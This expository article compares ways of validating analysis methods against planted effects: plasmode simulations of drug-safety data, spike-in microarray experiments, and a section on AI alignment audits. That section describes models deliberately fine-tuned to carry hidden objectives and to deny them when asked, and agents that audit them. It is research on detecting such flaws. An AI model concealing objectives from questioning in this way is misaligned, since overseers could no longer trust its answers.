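# Testing AI audits with planted flaws: lessons from plasmode simulations and spike-in controls

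## Why methods are tested on effects put there on purpose

Researchers often test a method of analysis on a problem whose answer they already know. They take real material, such as patient records, tissue samples or share prices, add an effect of known size, and see whether the method finds it. Statisticians call the resulting data set a plasmode. Genomics laboratories add known quantities of known molecules, called spike-in controls, to biological samples, and econometricians test their methods on invented laws. People who check AI models for hidden flaws use the same idea. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team, or another AI system, has to find it.

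A method for finding hidden things is hard to grade on ordinary real cases because nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* (Gadbury, Xiang and colleagues, 2008) compares 15 statistical methods using measurements of how active 31,042 genes were in two groups of rats, one of which had received a dietary supplement. Among other things, the methods estimate what share of the genes the supplement did not affect. Two of them are designed to overestimate this share. The estimates of the other 13 ranged from 74.2% to 83.7%, a difference of nearly 3,000 genes, and nothing in the rat data shows which method came closest. A drug-safety researcher looking for a side effect in hospital records has the same problem, as does an auditor looking for a hidden objective in an AI model.

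### Three ways to have the answer in advance

The most common remedy is to simulate all the data. A computer draws patients or genes from probability distributions that the researcher has specified, so the researcher knows the whole truth about them. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of one statistics journal. In 97 of them the data came from a formula, and in 69 of those 97 none of the numbers in the formula came from real data.

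Researchers can produce as much invented data as they need and include extremes that no real sample contains, which makes such data useful for finding out where a method fails. But invented data leave out anything the researcher did not think of. Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, point out that with many variables it is hard even to specify how they depend on one another, and that researchers may then assume that some are independent.

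A researcher can instead look for real cases where the answer is known from another source. In *The use of plasmodes as a supplement to simulations*, Vaughan, Divers and colleagues (2009) tested three programs that estimate how much of an individual's genome comes from each of several founding populations. They used crossbred mice because the breeding scheme fixes those proportions. All three programs did well on simple crosses, but their performance varied greatly when the mice had three founding populations.

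Because the mice were actually bred, nobody had to model how their chromosomes recombine. But breeding animals is slow and expensive, and for many questions the equivalent experiment would be unethical. Researchers also can't choose the size of the effects. And solved cases may be easier than unsolved ones, so the faults already found are probably a poor guide to those that haven't been.

Inserting an effect is a compromise. The researcher starts from a real data set, sample or model, called the carrier, and changes one thing in it. The carrier keeps its own correlations, measurement errors and oddities, which nobody has to specify, while the researcher decides how large the inserted effect is and where it goes. However, the test can only cover conditions that the carrier contains. Real data are also harder to get than simulated data. Muddiman, Aiello Battan and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodological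 Review of Simulation Studies Published in Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety*, found five plasmode studies among 42 simulation studies in that journal. They suspect that part of the reason is limited access to patient data, which requires ethical approval.

The effect itself is still invented. Schreck and colleagues warn that a made-up outcome formula can wipe out real associations in the carrier, and that it favours any method built on a similar formula. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, note that there is little empirical support for the usual claim that a real carrier makes a study more realistic. They tested the claim by inventing a "true" world and measuring how well studies with a real carrier and fully artificial studies recovered the correct performance and ranking of several classification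 methods. Mistakes about the background variables hurt the fully artificial studies, while mistakes about the outcome formula hurt both kinds, so a real carrier protects the researcher from the first kind of mistake but not the second.

### Five steps

Tests with inserted effects follow much the same scheme in every field. The rat study is small enough to show it.

1. Choose a carrier. Gadbury and colleagues took eight arrays, chips that each measure the activity of all 31,042 genes in a tissue sample, from rats that had not received the supplement. They split the eight at random into two groups of four. Any difference between the two groups is then an accident of the split or of the laboratory, and the supplement has nothing to do with it.
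2. Insert an effect. They picked between 5% and 20% of the genes at random and gave them differences between the two groups. The sizes of these differences came from the original comparison of supplemented and control rats.
3. Check the insertion. The effect has to be present at the intended size, and the rest of the carrier has to be as it was. Gadbury and colleagues looked at the two groups before adding anything and found about the spread of results that chance alone produces. The step is easy to skip: Karim (2026), in *When bad adjustment looks good*, examined a plasmode program that usually assigned a simulated patient somebody else's probability of treatment, and it raised no error.
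4. Run the method without telling it the answer. Each of the 15 methods received a list of p-values, one for each gene. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.
5. Score the result against the inserted truth, and repeat. Gadbury and colleagues built 100 data sets for every combination of settings.

In the version built on ten control arrays from older rats, most methods overestimated the share of unaffected genes when it was really 80% and underestimated it when it was really 90%. Comparing the methods on the original data could not have revealed these errors.

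### How to keep score

When a method sorts cases into flagged and unflagged, two rates describe its performance. Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected cases that it flags wrongly. Suppose that 10% of the 31,042 genes carry an inserted effect and that a test flags every gene with a p-value below 0.01. By the definition of a p-value, about 1% of the unaffected genes will land below that line by accident. If the test also catches 1,242 of the affected genes (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), the counts are these:

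| | No inserted effect | Inserted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 27,659 | 1,862 |
| Flagged | 279 | 1,242 |

The method flags 1,242 of the 3,104 affected genes, a sensitivity of 40%, and 279 of the 27,938 unaffected genes, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because unaffected genes are so numerous, those 279 false alarms make up 18% of the 1,521 flagged genes. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, and it depends on how common real effects are as well as on the method.

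Other methods estimate a quantity, such as how much a drug raises the risk of death, and are usually scored on bias and coverage. Bias is the average of the estimates over many repetitions minus the true value. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the confidence interval, the range that a method gives around its estimate, contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but a method with no bias can have much lower coverage if its intervals are too narrow.

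Both scores are estimates from a limited number of repetitions. A measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points after 100 repetitions and 0.7 after 1,000, according to the formula that Morris and colleagues give. Of the 100 articles they reviewed, 93 did not mention this uncertainty.

Testers can also score a method against the wrong measure of the planted effect. *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (Karim, 2026) gives an example from a cohort of 5,735 hospital patients. The inserted treatment doubles a patient's odds of dying, which the analyst enters in the outcome formula as the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The same effect raises the probability of death by 0.13, averaged over the actual patients. A method that correctly estimates 0.13 looks badly biased if testers score it against 0.69.

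### The same test for AI models

A language model is a program that continues text. Training gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, using an enormous body of writing, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions politely. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as a list of rules, so developers cannot look up whether training has also produced an unwanted tendency, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. A hidden objective is an unwanted goal that the model pursues without disclosing it.

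In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden or unintended behaviours and objectives. If an auditor finds nothing in a commercial model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed the flaw, and the auditor cannot tell which from the audit alone. So researchers build model organisms, AI models that they deliberately train to show a flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. In an auditing game, auditors search such a model without knowing what its makers planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025.

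The largest collection of such tests so far discussed here is AuditBench, and it follows the same five steps as the rat study.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also varied the training method, producing 56 models in total, and trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

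To check that the behaviours had been planted, the researchers put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring its behaviour out and had another language model grade the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. An investigator agent, an AI system that questions the model using a set of tools, carried out the audit. It was told that the model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

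Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the best of the extra tools. These figures are sensitivities, and they are fairly generous because the agent had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the figures don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

### Where the word "plasmode" comes from

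The word is older than any of these applications and once had a wider meaning. The psychologist Raymond Cattell worked on factor analysis, a technique used to look for a few underlying variables behind the correlations among many measurements. In psychology, these variables are things like intelligence, which nobody can observe directly to check the result. So Cattell and Sullivan (1962), in *The scientific nature of factors*, applied the technique to cups of coffee, whose properties they already understood.

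Five years later, the monograph *A general plasmode* (Cattell and Jaspers, 1967) offered a data set for exercises and research in factor analysis. It defined a plasmode as any collection of numbers known for certain to fit a given mathematical model. The numbers could come from a real, usually mechanical, situation that was bound to produce them, or someone could calculate them to fit, so even fully artificial data could be a plasmode under this definition.

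In 2008, Gadbury and colleagues described plasmodes as data sets "derived from real data but for which some truth is known". The researcher knows what was planted but may know very little about the rest of the data. A year later, Vaughan and colleagues used a narrower definition that required data from natural biological processes, which excludes outcomes calculated by a computer. Schreck and colleagues later distinguished biological plasmodes, which come from a laboratory, from statistical plasmodes, which come from resampling an existing data set and computing new outcomes for it.

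In research on cause and effect, "plasmode" now mostly refers to the statistical kind. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) requires at least part of the data to come from records drawn at random, with replacement, from a source data set. A tissue sample with added molecules doesn't meet that definition, although it was the first example of a plasmode that Gadbury and colleagues gave. Epidemiologists mostly use the word for the method that Jessica Franklin and colleagues published in 2014, which keeps real patients and their treatments but generates the outcomes with a formula.

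## Epidemiology: real patients with a simulated treatment effect

Franklin's method comes from research on the safety and effectiveness of medicines, which relies mostly on insurance claims and medical records. These studies compare patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, and the two groups usually differ in other ways. If doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients, many of its users will die even if the drug is harmless. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and they adjust for it using covariates, which are other recorded facts about each patient, such as age and earlier diagnoses.

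Different ways of adjusting can give different results. Souli, Trudel and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios*, studied job stress and blood pressure in 1,576 office workers in Québec. One method estimated that blood pressure was 0.19 mm Hg higher in workers whose stress had begun during the study than in workers who had never been under stress. Another estimated a difference of 1.60 mm Hg. Both estimates were very uncertain, and nothing in the records shows which is closer to the truth.

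Franklin, Schneeweiss and colleagues doubted whether methods with a good record in small, simple studies would work in large healthcare databases, and they thought ordinary simulations miss important features of claims data. In *Plasmode simulation for the evaluation of pharmacoepidemiologic methods in complex healthcare databases* (2014), they proposed making many simulated copies of a real study, each with a treatment effect of known size.

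### The algorithm

Several plasmode studies have used the cohort of 5,735 hospital patients from section 1. All the patients were critically ill, and some received a right-heart catheter, a tube that doctors thread through a vein into the heart to measure the pressure there. The data include 50 covariates for each patient and whether the patient died in hospital. A researcher could test methods on this cohort as follows.

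1. Fit an outcome model to the real cohort. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death this is usually a logistic regression: log odds of death = a + b × treatment + c₁ × covariate 1 + … + c₅₀ × covariate 50. The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Franklin and colleagues worked with the time until an event, so, as Schreck and colleagues describe, they fitted two Cox models, which are regressions for waiting times. One was for the event and the other for the moment when a patient drops out of the records.
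2. Set the true effect. The researcher replaces b with a chosen value. Karim used 0.69, which doubles every patient's odds of dying. The researcher can also multiply the c's to make confounding stronger or weaker, and then adjusts a until the desired share of patients has the event (half of them, in Karim's study).
3. Resample the patients. The computer draws patients at random from the cohort, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each brings along all 50 covariates and, in the original version, the treatment that he or she really received.
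4. Replace the outcomes. The computer discards what really happened to each patient and draws death or survival from the formula. Suppose a patient's covariates imply a 20% risk of death without the catheter, which is odds of 0.25. With the catheter the odds are 0.5 and the risk is 33%.
5. Run every method under test on the simulated data set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 hundreds or thousands of times, and compare the estimates with the true effect.

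### Where the treatments come from

Step 3 has two versions. Pamela Shaw and colleagues call the original Sample Treatment and the other Generate Treatment in *A cautionary note*, which section 1 cited for its definition of a plasmode. In Generate Treatment, the computer resamples only the covariates. It then randomly decides whether each patient is treated, using the patient's propensity score, which is the probability of treatment given the covariates. The researcher usually estimates this score from the real cohort.

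Sample Treatment is attractive because it keeps the real links between the covariates and the treatment, and nobody has to write a formula for how doctors choose. Researchers still use it. *Can supervised deep learning architecture outperform autoencoders in building propensity score models* describes 1,000 data sets of 3,500 patients each from the catheter cohort, all with their real treatments. *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* applies the same design to obesity and diabetes in a US health survey. The software package *Plasmode*, by Franklin, Abdia and Wang, can simulate the treatment, the outcome or both. For treatments that change over time, such as job stress in Québec, the algorithms of Souli and colleagues simulate both the later exposures and the later covariates.

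### Patients with only one possible treatment

Many methods of adjustment rely on the propensity score, and the simplest is weighting. A patient who had a 25% chance of receiving the catheter and did receive it counts four times, to also represent three similar patients who didn't. An untreated patient with the same propensity score counts 1.33 times. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each resemble the whole cohort.

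This works only if every kind of patient could have received either treatment, a condition epidemiologists call positivity, or overlap. Sample Treatment violates this condition whenever the covariates are detailed. With 50 covariates, hardly any two patients are alike, so a given combination of age, diagnoses and laboratory values belongs to one person, who either had the catheter or did not. That combination always comes with the same treatment in the simulated data sets. Its true propensity score in the simulation is therefore 0 or 1, even if every patient in the real population could have received either treatment.

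When every simulated data set reuses the treatments of the same cohort, it also reuses any chance imbalance in who was treated. Suppose four similar patients each had a 25% chance of treatment. On average one of the four would be treated, but in the real cohort it may have been two. Over many new studies, such surpluses and shortfalls would cancel out. Averaging over 100,000 simulated data sets leaves the imbalance in place because they all share the same treatments, and the tester mistakes it for a bias of the method.

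Shaw and colleagues give a formula for this bias when weighting estimates the average outcome under treatment:

bias = average over all patients of (A − g) / g × m

Here A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, g is the estimated propensity score, and m is the patient's expected outcome under treatment. If one of the four similar patients received treatment, their contributions are 3m, −m, −m and −m, which sum to zero. If two did, the sum is 4m. Over the whole cohort these chance imbalances partly cancel, and the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients. But the standard error, the typical scatter of the estimates from one data set to the next, shrinks at the same rate, so a larger cohort does not make the bias negligible relative to the standard error.

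The same thing happens in a randomised trial. Everyone has the same chance of treatment, so a plain comparison of the two groups is unbiased. But any single randomisation leaves the groups slightly unequal, and Sample Treatment keeps reusing that one randomisation. As a result, even the plain comparison looked biased in the trials that Shaw and colleagues simulated.

### How much it matters

Shaw and colleagues compared the two designs in five scenarios, with 100,000 simulated data sets for each design and sample size. Four scenarios used fully artificial source data. The fifth started from the records of 50,337 people in Washington State who had begun antidepressants or psychotherapy for depression, with self-harm as the outcome. The table shows the size of the bias divided by the standard error. In the artificial scenarios, every method that needed a formula had the correct one, so a large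 value there comes from the simulation design.

| Scenario | Method | Sample Treatment | Generate Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous outcome, 1,000 patients | Weighting | 0.620 | 0.016 |
| | Matching on the propensity score | 0.658 | 0.041 |
| | Outcome regression | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Common yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 patients | Weighting | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Outcome in 5% of patients, 10,000 patients | Weighting | 0.747 | 0.004 |
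| | Outcome regression | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Depression records, outcome in 5%, 10,000 patients | Weighting | 0.195 | 0.042 |

For the continuous outcome, the ratio for weighting and for regression on the propensity score was about ten times as large or more under Sample Treatment. For the rare outcome, the ratio for weighting was nearly 200 times as large. The ratio for outcome regression, which does not use the propensity score, was the same under both designs. So a tester who used Sample Treatment would conclude that outcome regression is much less biased than weighting, when most of the gap comes from how the tester built the data.

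Some of these multiples compare two tiny numbers, so the differences matter less than they seem to. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a bias of 0.62 standard errors lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 90%, and a bias of 0.75 lowers it to about 88%. A bias of 0.04 has no visible effect. With the common yes-or-no outcome, coverage was good under both designs. With the depression records, weighting had 95.3% coverage under one design and 95.1% under the other.

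The size of the bias also depends on the source cohort. According to the paper's mathematical result, the frozen accident behaves like a single random draw, so another cohort of the same size would give a different figure and could by chance give almost none. In the continuous scenario with 10,000 patients, the ratio under Sample Treatment was only 0.033 for weighting but 0.445 for matching. The "ten times" figure therefore illustrates the problem but can't be used as a correction factor.

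Shaw and colleagues recommend Generate Treatment, but they also checked whether it loses what Sample Treatment is supposed to preserve. In the simulations from the depression records, the correlation of the treatment with each covariate was nearly identical under the two designs. This is good evidence that Generate Treatment preserves these correlations, although a propensity formula could still get more complicated patterns wrong.

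### Flexible estimators

Outside simulations, researchers rarely know the correct formulas for how treatment and outcome depend on the covariates, so many now use machine learning to estimate these relationships. Karim tested such methods on the catheter cohort, with 1,000 simulated data sets per setting.

Two of the methods combine an outcome model with a propensity model. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment and then uses the propensity score to correct the predictions. Augmented weighting puts the same two ingredients together differently. Both are "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data they come out right if either of the two models is right. Karim fitted the models with a super learner, which blends the predictions of several algorithms, here including logistic regression, splines and random forests, according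 to how well each predicts patients left out of the fitting. This is how often the 95% intervals contained the true risk difference:

| Method | Sample Treatment | Generate Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression (logistic) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Weighting (logistic) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Augmented weighting with super learner | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| TMLE with super learner | 0.29 | 0.94 |

TMLE with plain logistic regressions in place of the super learner had a coverage of 0.93 under Sample Treatment, so the collapse in coverage comes from combining a flexible model with the frozen treatments. Some patients occur several times in a resampled data set, always with the same treatment. A flexible propensity model such as a random forest can learn this pattern, which moves its estimates towards 0 and 1, where weighting breaks down. A logistic regression with one coefficient per covariate is too rigid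 to identify individual patients. Karim warns against being reassured by the good coverage of the simple methods, since it results from their rigidity and the simulated data are just as defective for them.

Two further experiments support this explanation. TMLE programs usually keep estimated propensity scores away from 0 and 1 by setting a floor and a matching ceiling. As Karim lowered the floor from 0.10 to 0.01 under Sample Treatment, the bias grew from 0.008 to 0.040, nearly a third of the true risk difference of 0.13. Under Generate Treatment, the bias stayed at about zero.

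Karim also tried cross-fitting, a standard precaution in which the researcher fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to the rest. Across 500 data sets, this raised the coverage of TMLE from 0.31 to 0.50 and that of augmented weighting from 0.59 to 0.80. Part of the failure was therefore overfitting, and Karim attributes the rest to the missing overlap. Copies of the same patient can also end up in both parts of the data, which may make cross-fitting less effective.

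### Coarse covariates

Karim agrees with Shaw and colleagues that the treatment should be generated, and that simple estimators keep their coverage under Sample Treatment when the outcome is common and binary. They differ on how general the problem is. Shaw and colleagues write that a resampled patient's probability of treatment is always 0 or 1. Strictly, this is true only if no other patient has the same covariates. If the data contained only sex and ten-year age band, every combination would include both treated and untreated patients, so the overlap would remain.

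To show this, Karim replaced the 50 covariates of the catheter cohort with a single coarse one, the patient's propensity-score group. With six groups, TMLE with the super learner had a coverage of 0.95 under Sample Treatment, compared with 0.29 with all 50 covariates. Coarsening also simplifies the estimation problem in other ways, so the higher coverage alone proves little. But Karim also calculated the overlap without using an estimator. The rarer treatment had a probability of at least 0.18 in the coarse groups, while the minimum with all 50 covariates was zero.

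This fixes Sample Treatment only where the method is least useful. The overlap disappears when the data include the full detail of real records, and that detail is why researchers build plasmodes from them.

The mathematical appendix of Shaw and colleagues suggests the opposite of Karim's results on flexible methods. It states that the bias of weighting vanishes if the propensity model is flexible enough to reproduce the cohort's accidental imbalances, because the weights then cancel them. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the appendix describes weighting as the cohort grows very large, while Karim tested other estimators on 5,735 patients with 50 covariates each. These results don't justify assuming that more flexible models make Sample Treatment either safe or unsafe in general. Karim's evidence comes from one cohort, one inserted effect and one set of algorithms.

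Generate Treatment has a drawback too, because the researcher has to invent the rule that assigns treatments. Karim's version keeps every patient's probability of treatment between 0.05 and 0.95, whereas the estimated propensity scores in the real cohort go down to 0.003. Karim regards the limit as a setting of the test that the researcher should report along with the results. But patients who almost never receive a treatment make weighting difficult, so a test that gives each of them at least a 5% chance is easier in that respect than the real cohort. Regenerating the treatment also doesn't change the outcome formula, so the test still favours methods built on the same formula.

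### Which true effect to score against

Even with a sound design, testers can mistakenly score a method against the coefficient in the outcome formula. That coefficient compares the odds of death with and without treatment for patients with the same covariates, so it is a conditional effect. Weighting and TMLE usually estimate a marginal effect, which compares what would happen if everyone in the cohort received the treatment with what would happen if nobody did. The two effects differ even if the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

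Suppose half the patients have a 20% risk of death without treatment, the other half have an 80% risk, and the treatment doubles everyone's odds.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk half | 20% | 33% | 2 |
| High-risk half | 80% | 89% | 2 |
| Everyone | 50% | 61% | 1.57 |

The odds ratio is 2 in each half and 1.57 in the whole group, although nothing confounds the comparison. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. Risk differences are collapsible, so the overall difference of 11 percentage points is the average of the differences in the two halves.

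In Karim's catheter cohort, the inserted conditional log odds ratio is 0.69, the marginal log odds ratio for the cohort as a whole is 0.62, and the risk difference is the 0.13 already mentioned. Each is the correct answer to a different question. A perfect estimate of the risk difference, scored against 0.69, appears to have a bias of −0.56, which is more than four times the effect itself and large enough to prompt a second look. A correct estimate of the marginal log odds ratio would appear to have a bias of −0.07, or 10%, which looks just like the confounding that a mediocre method leaves behind. A logistic regression with all the covariates would score perfectly because it estimates the conditional effect.

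The remedy is a short calculation called standardisation. For every patient in the cohort, the researcher uses the outcome formula to compute the risk of death with treatment and the risk without it, and then averages the differences:

true risk difference = average over all patients of (risk if treated − risk if untreated)

The researcher wrote the formula, so nothing has to be estimated. The marginal odds ratio comes from averaging each of the same two columns of risks separately. The mistake is harmless only when the inserted effect is null, because then every version of the effect is null. The obesity study mentioned above had a true odds ratio of 1 in its main scenario, which corresponds to a risk difference of 0. The catheter study had a true odds ratio of 0.7, so anyone scoring a risk difference against it would have to convert it first.

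### Real patients or artificial ones

Plasmode simulation would be worth the effort if real covariates made the assessment of a method more accurate. Muddiman and colleagues express the usual view when they describe it as "enhancing external validity". The most direct test of this view is the set of experiments by Stolte and colleagues with an invented "true" world (section 1), which show that whether real covariates help depends heavily on how the researcher resamples.

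In a first study in 2024, Stolte and colleagues tested how well each kind of simulation predicts the average squared error of the coefficients in ordinary linear regression. To establish the correct value, they generated 25 million data sets from each true data-generating process. The artificial simulation always predicted the error better than the plasmode when it used the correct distribution of the covariates. The researchers then made its assumptions gradually worse until the plasmode did better. The table gives the first wrong value at which this happened, for data sets of 100 records in which every covariate has a standard deviation of 1.

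| Wrong assumption in the artificial study | Covariates | Plasmode: 100 records out of 1,000 | Plasmode: the same 100 records every time | Plasmode: 100 draws with replacement from 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between covariates (truth: 0.2) | 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| | 50 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Mean of half the covariates (truth: 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| | 50 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.70 |

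When the source was ten times as large as the data sets drawn from it, the plasmode came closer to the true error than the artificial study did as soon as the artificial study's assumptions were slightly wrong. But when 100 records were drawn with replacement from only 100, with 50 covariates, the artificial study could assume a correlation of 0.7 where the truth was 0.2 and still come closer. The plasmode then overstated the true error by roughly 250%, probably because of duplicate records. A hundred draws with replacement contain only about 63 different records, which is very few for estimating 51 coefficients, so the regression looks much less precise than it is.

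Franklin's algorithm also draws with replacement. But the distortion depends on the ratio of covariates to patients, and it should be small with 50 covariates and 5,735 patients. It is a greater concern in small clinical data sets with many measurements.

The 2024 study also tried an intermediate approach, estimating means and correlations from 1,000 real records and simulating artificial records to match. This worked well, but the true covariates were normally distributed in every scenario, so their means and correlations described them fully. Medical records are full of skewed costs, rare diagnoses and missing values, which matching the correlations would not reproduce. Every version of the plasmode in the comparison did better than artificial simulations that made the covariates log-normal or binary instead of normal.

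In their 2025 study of five classification methods, Stolte and colleagues kept the data sets at 100 records and used up to 150 covariates. The plasmodes again got worse as the number of covariates grew, and the researchers call their scalability questionable. Subsampling had usually been the best option in the 2024 study, where it drew 100 records from a larger source. In 2025 it drew only 63 of the 100 records, which left the classifiers with less to learn from, and it often did badly. Reusing all 100 records and drawing new outcomes each time often worked better. With only two covariates, this version frequently recovered the true ranking of the classifiers better than an artificial study with entirely correct assumptions.

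Neither study included a treatment, so they don't directly show how much a plasmode helps in judging methods for handling confounding. The Québec study by Souli and colleagues comes closer. They built two plasmodes. In the first, regression formulas generated the exposures, later covariates and blood pressures. In the second, which was more realistic, flexible models learned from the data generated them. They compared standard regression with weighting, TMLE and a version of outcome regression for exposures that change over time. The last of these did best overall, but in the more realistic plasmode no method gave unbiased estimates with adequate coverage for every pattern of exposure.

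## Genomics: known molecules added to real samples

Epidemiologists who build plasmodes insert an effect into existing records, while genomics laboratories can insert one earlier, by adding molecules to a sample before they measure it. The added molecules go through the same chemistry and instruments as the sample's own contents, so the test covers the laboratory work as well as the statistics.

### How laboratories measure gene activity

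When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it. Biologists call the amount of this RNA the gene's expression, and they usually compare it between two conditions, such as treated and untreated tissue. The ratio of the two amounts is the fold change.

Many of the best-studied spike-in experiments used microarrays made by Affymetrix. These are chips covered with short strands of DNA, called probes, each meant to bind the RNA of one gene. The laboratory extracts the RNA from a sample, makes labelled copies, washes them over the chip and scans it. A brighter spot means the sample contained more of the matching gene's RNA.

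Probes also catch some stray RNA from other genes, so even a gene with no RNA in the sample gives a signal. Affymetrix therefore placed its probes in pairs, one matching the gene exactly and one with a wrong letter in the middle. The second probe should catch mostly stray RNA, so its signal is used to estimate how much of the first probe's signal is stray. A group of such pairs for one gene is called a probe set.

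Software then subtracts the background signal, brings all the chips to a common scale (normalisation), combines the readings from each probe set into one number and tests whether that number differs between the conditions. Researchers can choose among several methods at every step. According to *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips revealed by a wholly defined control dataset* (Choe, Boutros and colleagues, 2005), different choices can turn the same data into lists of changed genes that overlap by as little as 60–70%.

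Suppose a laboratory adds a foreign RNA to two samples, with twice as much in the second. If everything works, the final fold change for that RNA is 2. If it is 1.4, some step in the laboratory work or the statistical analysis has shrunk the difference.

### The Latin-square experiments

Affymetrix ran two large experiments of this kind. In the later one, it added 42 RNAs to RNA from HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells that do not make those 42. The added RNAs formed 14 groups of three, and Affymetrix prepared 14 mixtures in which each group had a different concentration. In the first mixture, one group was absent and the other 13 had concentrations from 0.125 to 512 picomolar, doubling from group to group. In each later mixture, every group moved up one step, except the top group, which dropped to zero. Statisticians call this a Latin square. Every RNA takes every concentration once,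 so an RNA that binds badly cannot distort the results for just one concentration. Affymetrix put each mixture on three chips.

*Comparison of Affymetrix GeneChip expression measures* (Irizarry, Wu and Jaffee, 2006) compares 31 ways of processing the raw signals from the earlier experiment, which had the same rotating design but fewer added RNAs. The table shows four of them, with results converted from a logarithmic scale to fold changes. The first three columns of numbers show the fold change that each method gives, on average, when the true concentration doubles.

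| Method | Below 4 pM | 4 to 32 pM | Above 32 pM | Fold change that 1 in 1,000 unchanged genes exceeds | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRMA | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 0.70 |
| RMA without background correction | 1.12 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| RMA | 1.27 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| MAS 5.0 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 1.37 | 22 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is how close the first three numbers are to 2. All four methods understate the change at high concentrations, where the scanner no longer registers the full signal. The methods differ more at low concentrations, because stray RNA makes up much of the signal and some methods do not remove it.

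The next column shows how large a measured change must be to stand out from the noise. RMA without background correction estimates a doubling of a scarce RNA as a 1.12-fold change, while one unchanged gene in 1,000 exceeds 1.18-fold by chance. On a chip with 10,000 genes, about ten unchanged genes would therefore appear to change more than a typical scarce gene that really doubled. MAS 5.0 estimates the same doubling as 1.61-fold on average, but some unchanged genes appear to change more than 22-fold.

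The detection score combines the two. With genes listed by apparent fold change, it measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many of the truly doubled RNAs appear before the first 100 false alarms. MAS 5.0 is one of the most accurate methods at low concentrations but comes almost last in detection. However, laboratories usually run several chips per condition, and a statistical test that accounts for the noise can then allow a noisy method to detect changes well.

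The ranking also depends on how much RNA the testers add. The added RNAs gave much stronger signals than ordinary genes do, and methods with little or no background correction ranked highest in the original version of the benchmark. When Irizarry and colleagues scored low, medium and high concentrations separately and weighted each score by how common that concentration is in practice, GCRMA moved to the top. By then developers had submitted more than 50 methods to the benchmark's website, where they could tune them to data for which they knew the correct answers.

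Even the known answers in these experiments needed correcting. The official list for the earlier experiment had 14 added RNAs, but *A distribution-free convolution model for background correction of oligonucleotide microarray data* counts 18, after corrections by Affymetrix and others. In the later experiment, the 42 added RNAs also bind to 22 probe sets meant for other genes, according to *SiPaGene*, a paper on a database of expression data. A tester who doesn't know this would count a correct detection by one of those probe sets as a false alarm.

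### The Golden Spike data set

The Latin-square experiments had only a few dozen inserted effects, and nobody knew exactly what else was in the background RNA. Choe and colleagues wanted many more effects and a complete list of the contents. They made labelled RNA from 3,860 fruit-fly genes and mixed two samples from it. In the spike sample, 1,309 of the RNAs were between 1.2 and 4 times as concentrated as in the control sample. The other 2,551 had the same concentration in both. They ran each sample on three chips. Each chip had 14,010 probe sets, about 10,000 of which matched no RNA in either sample. Researchers later called this the Golden Spike data set. Everything in the samples was known, but they lacked the natural background RNA of the Latin-square experiments.

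Choe and colleagues processed the data in about 150 ways. With false discoveries limited to 10% of the flagged genes, the best combination found 93% of the RNAs that differed at least twofold, fewer than half of those that differed 1.5-fold, and none of those that differed 1.2-fold. MAS 5.0's way of subtracting stray signal, which did badly in the table above, worked best here. The researchers combined it with a statistical test that discounts faint, noisy signals. They also pointed out that the two samples in a Latin-square comparison are almost identical, so stray RNA adds about the same amount of signal to both and ignoring it has little effect on a method's results.

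More alarmingly, the software that laboratories use to estimate what share of their flagged genes are false discoveries gave estimates that were too low on the Golden Spike data. When the estimate was 5%, the true share was 18%, and when it was 10%, the true share was 30%. If this was generally true, published lists of genes contained far more errors than researchers believed.

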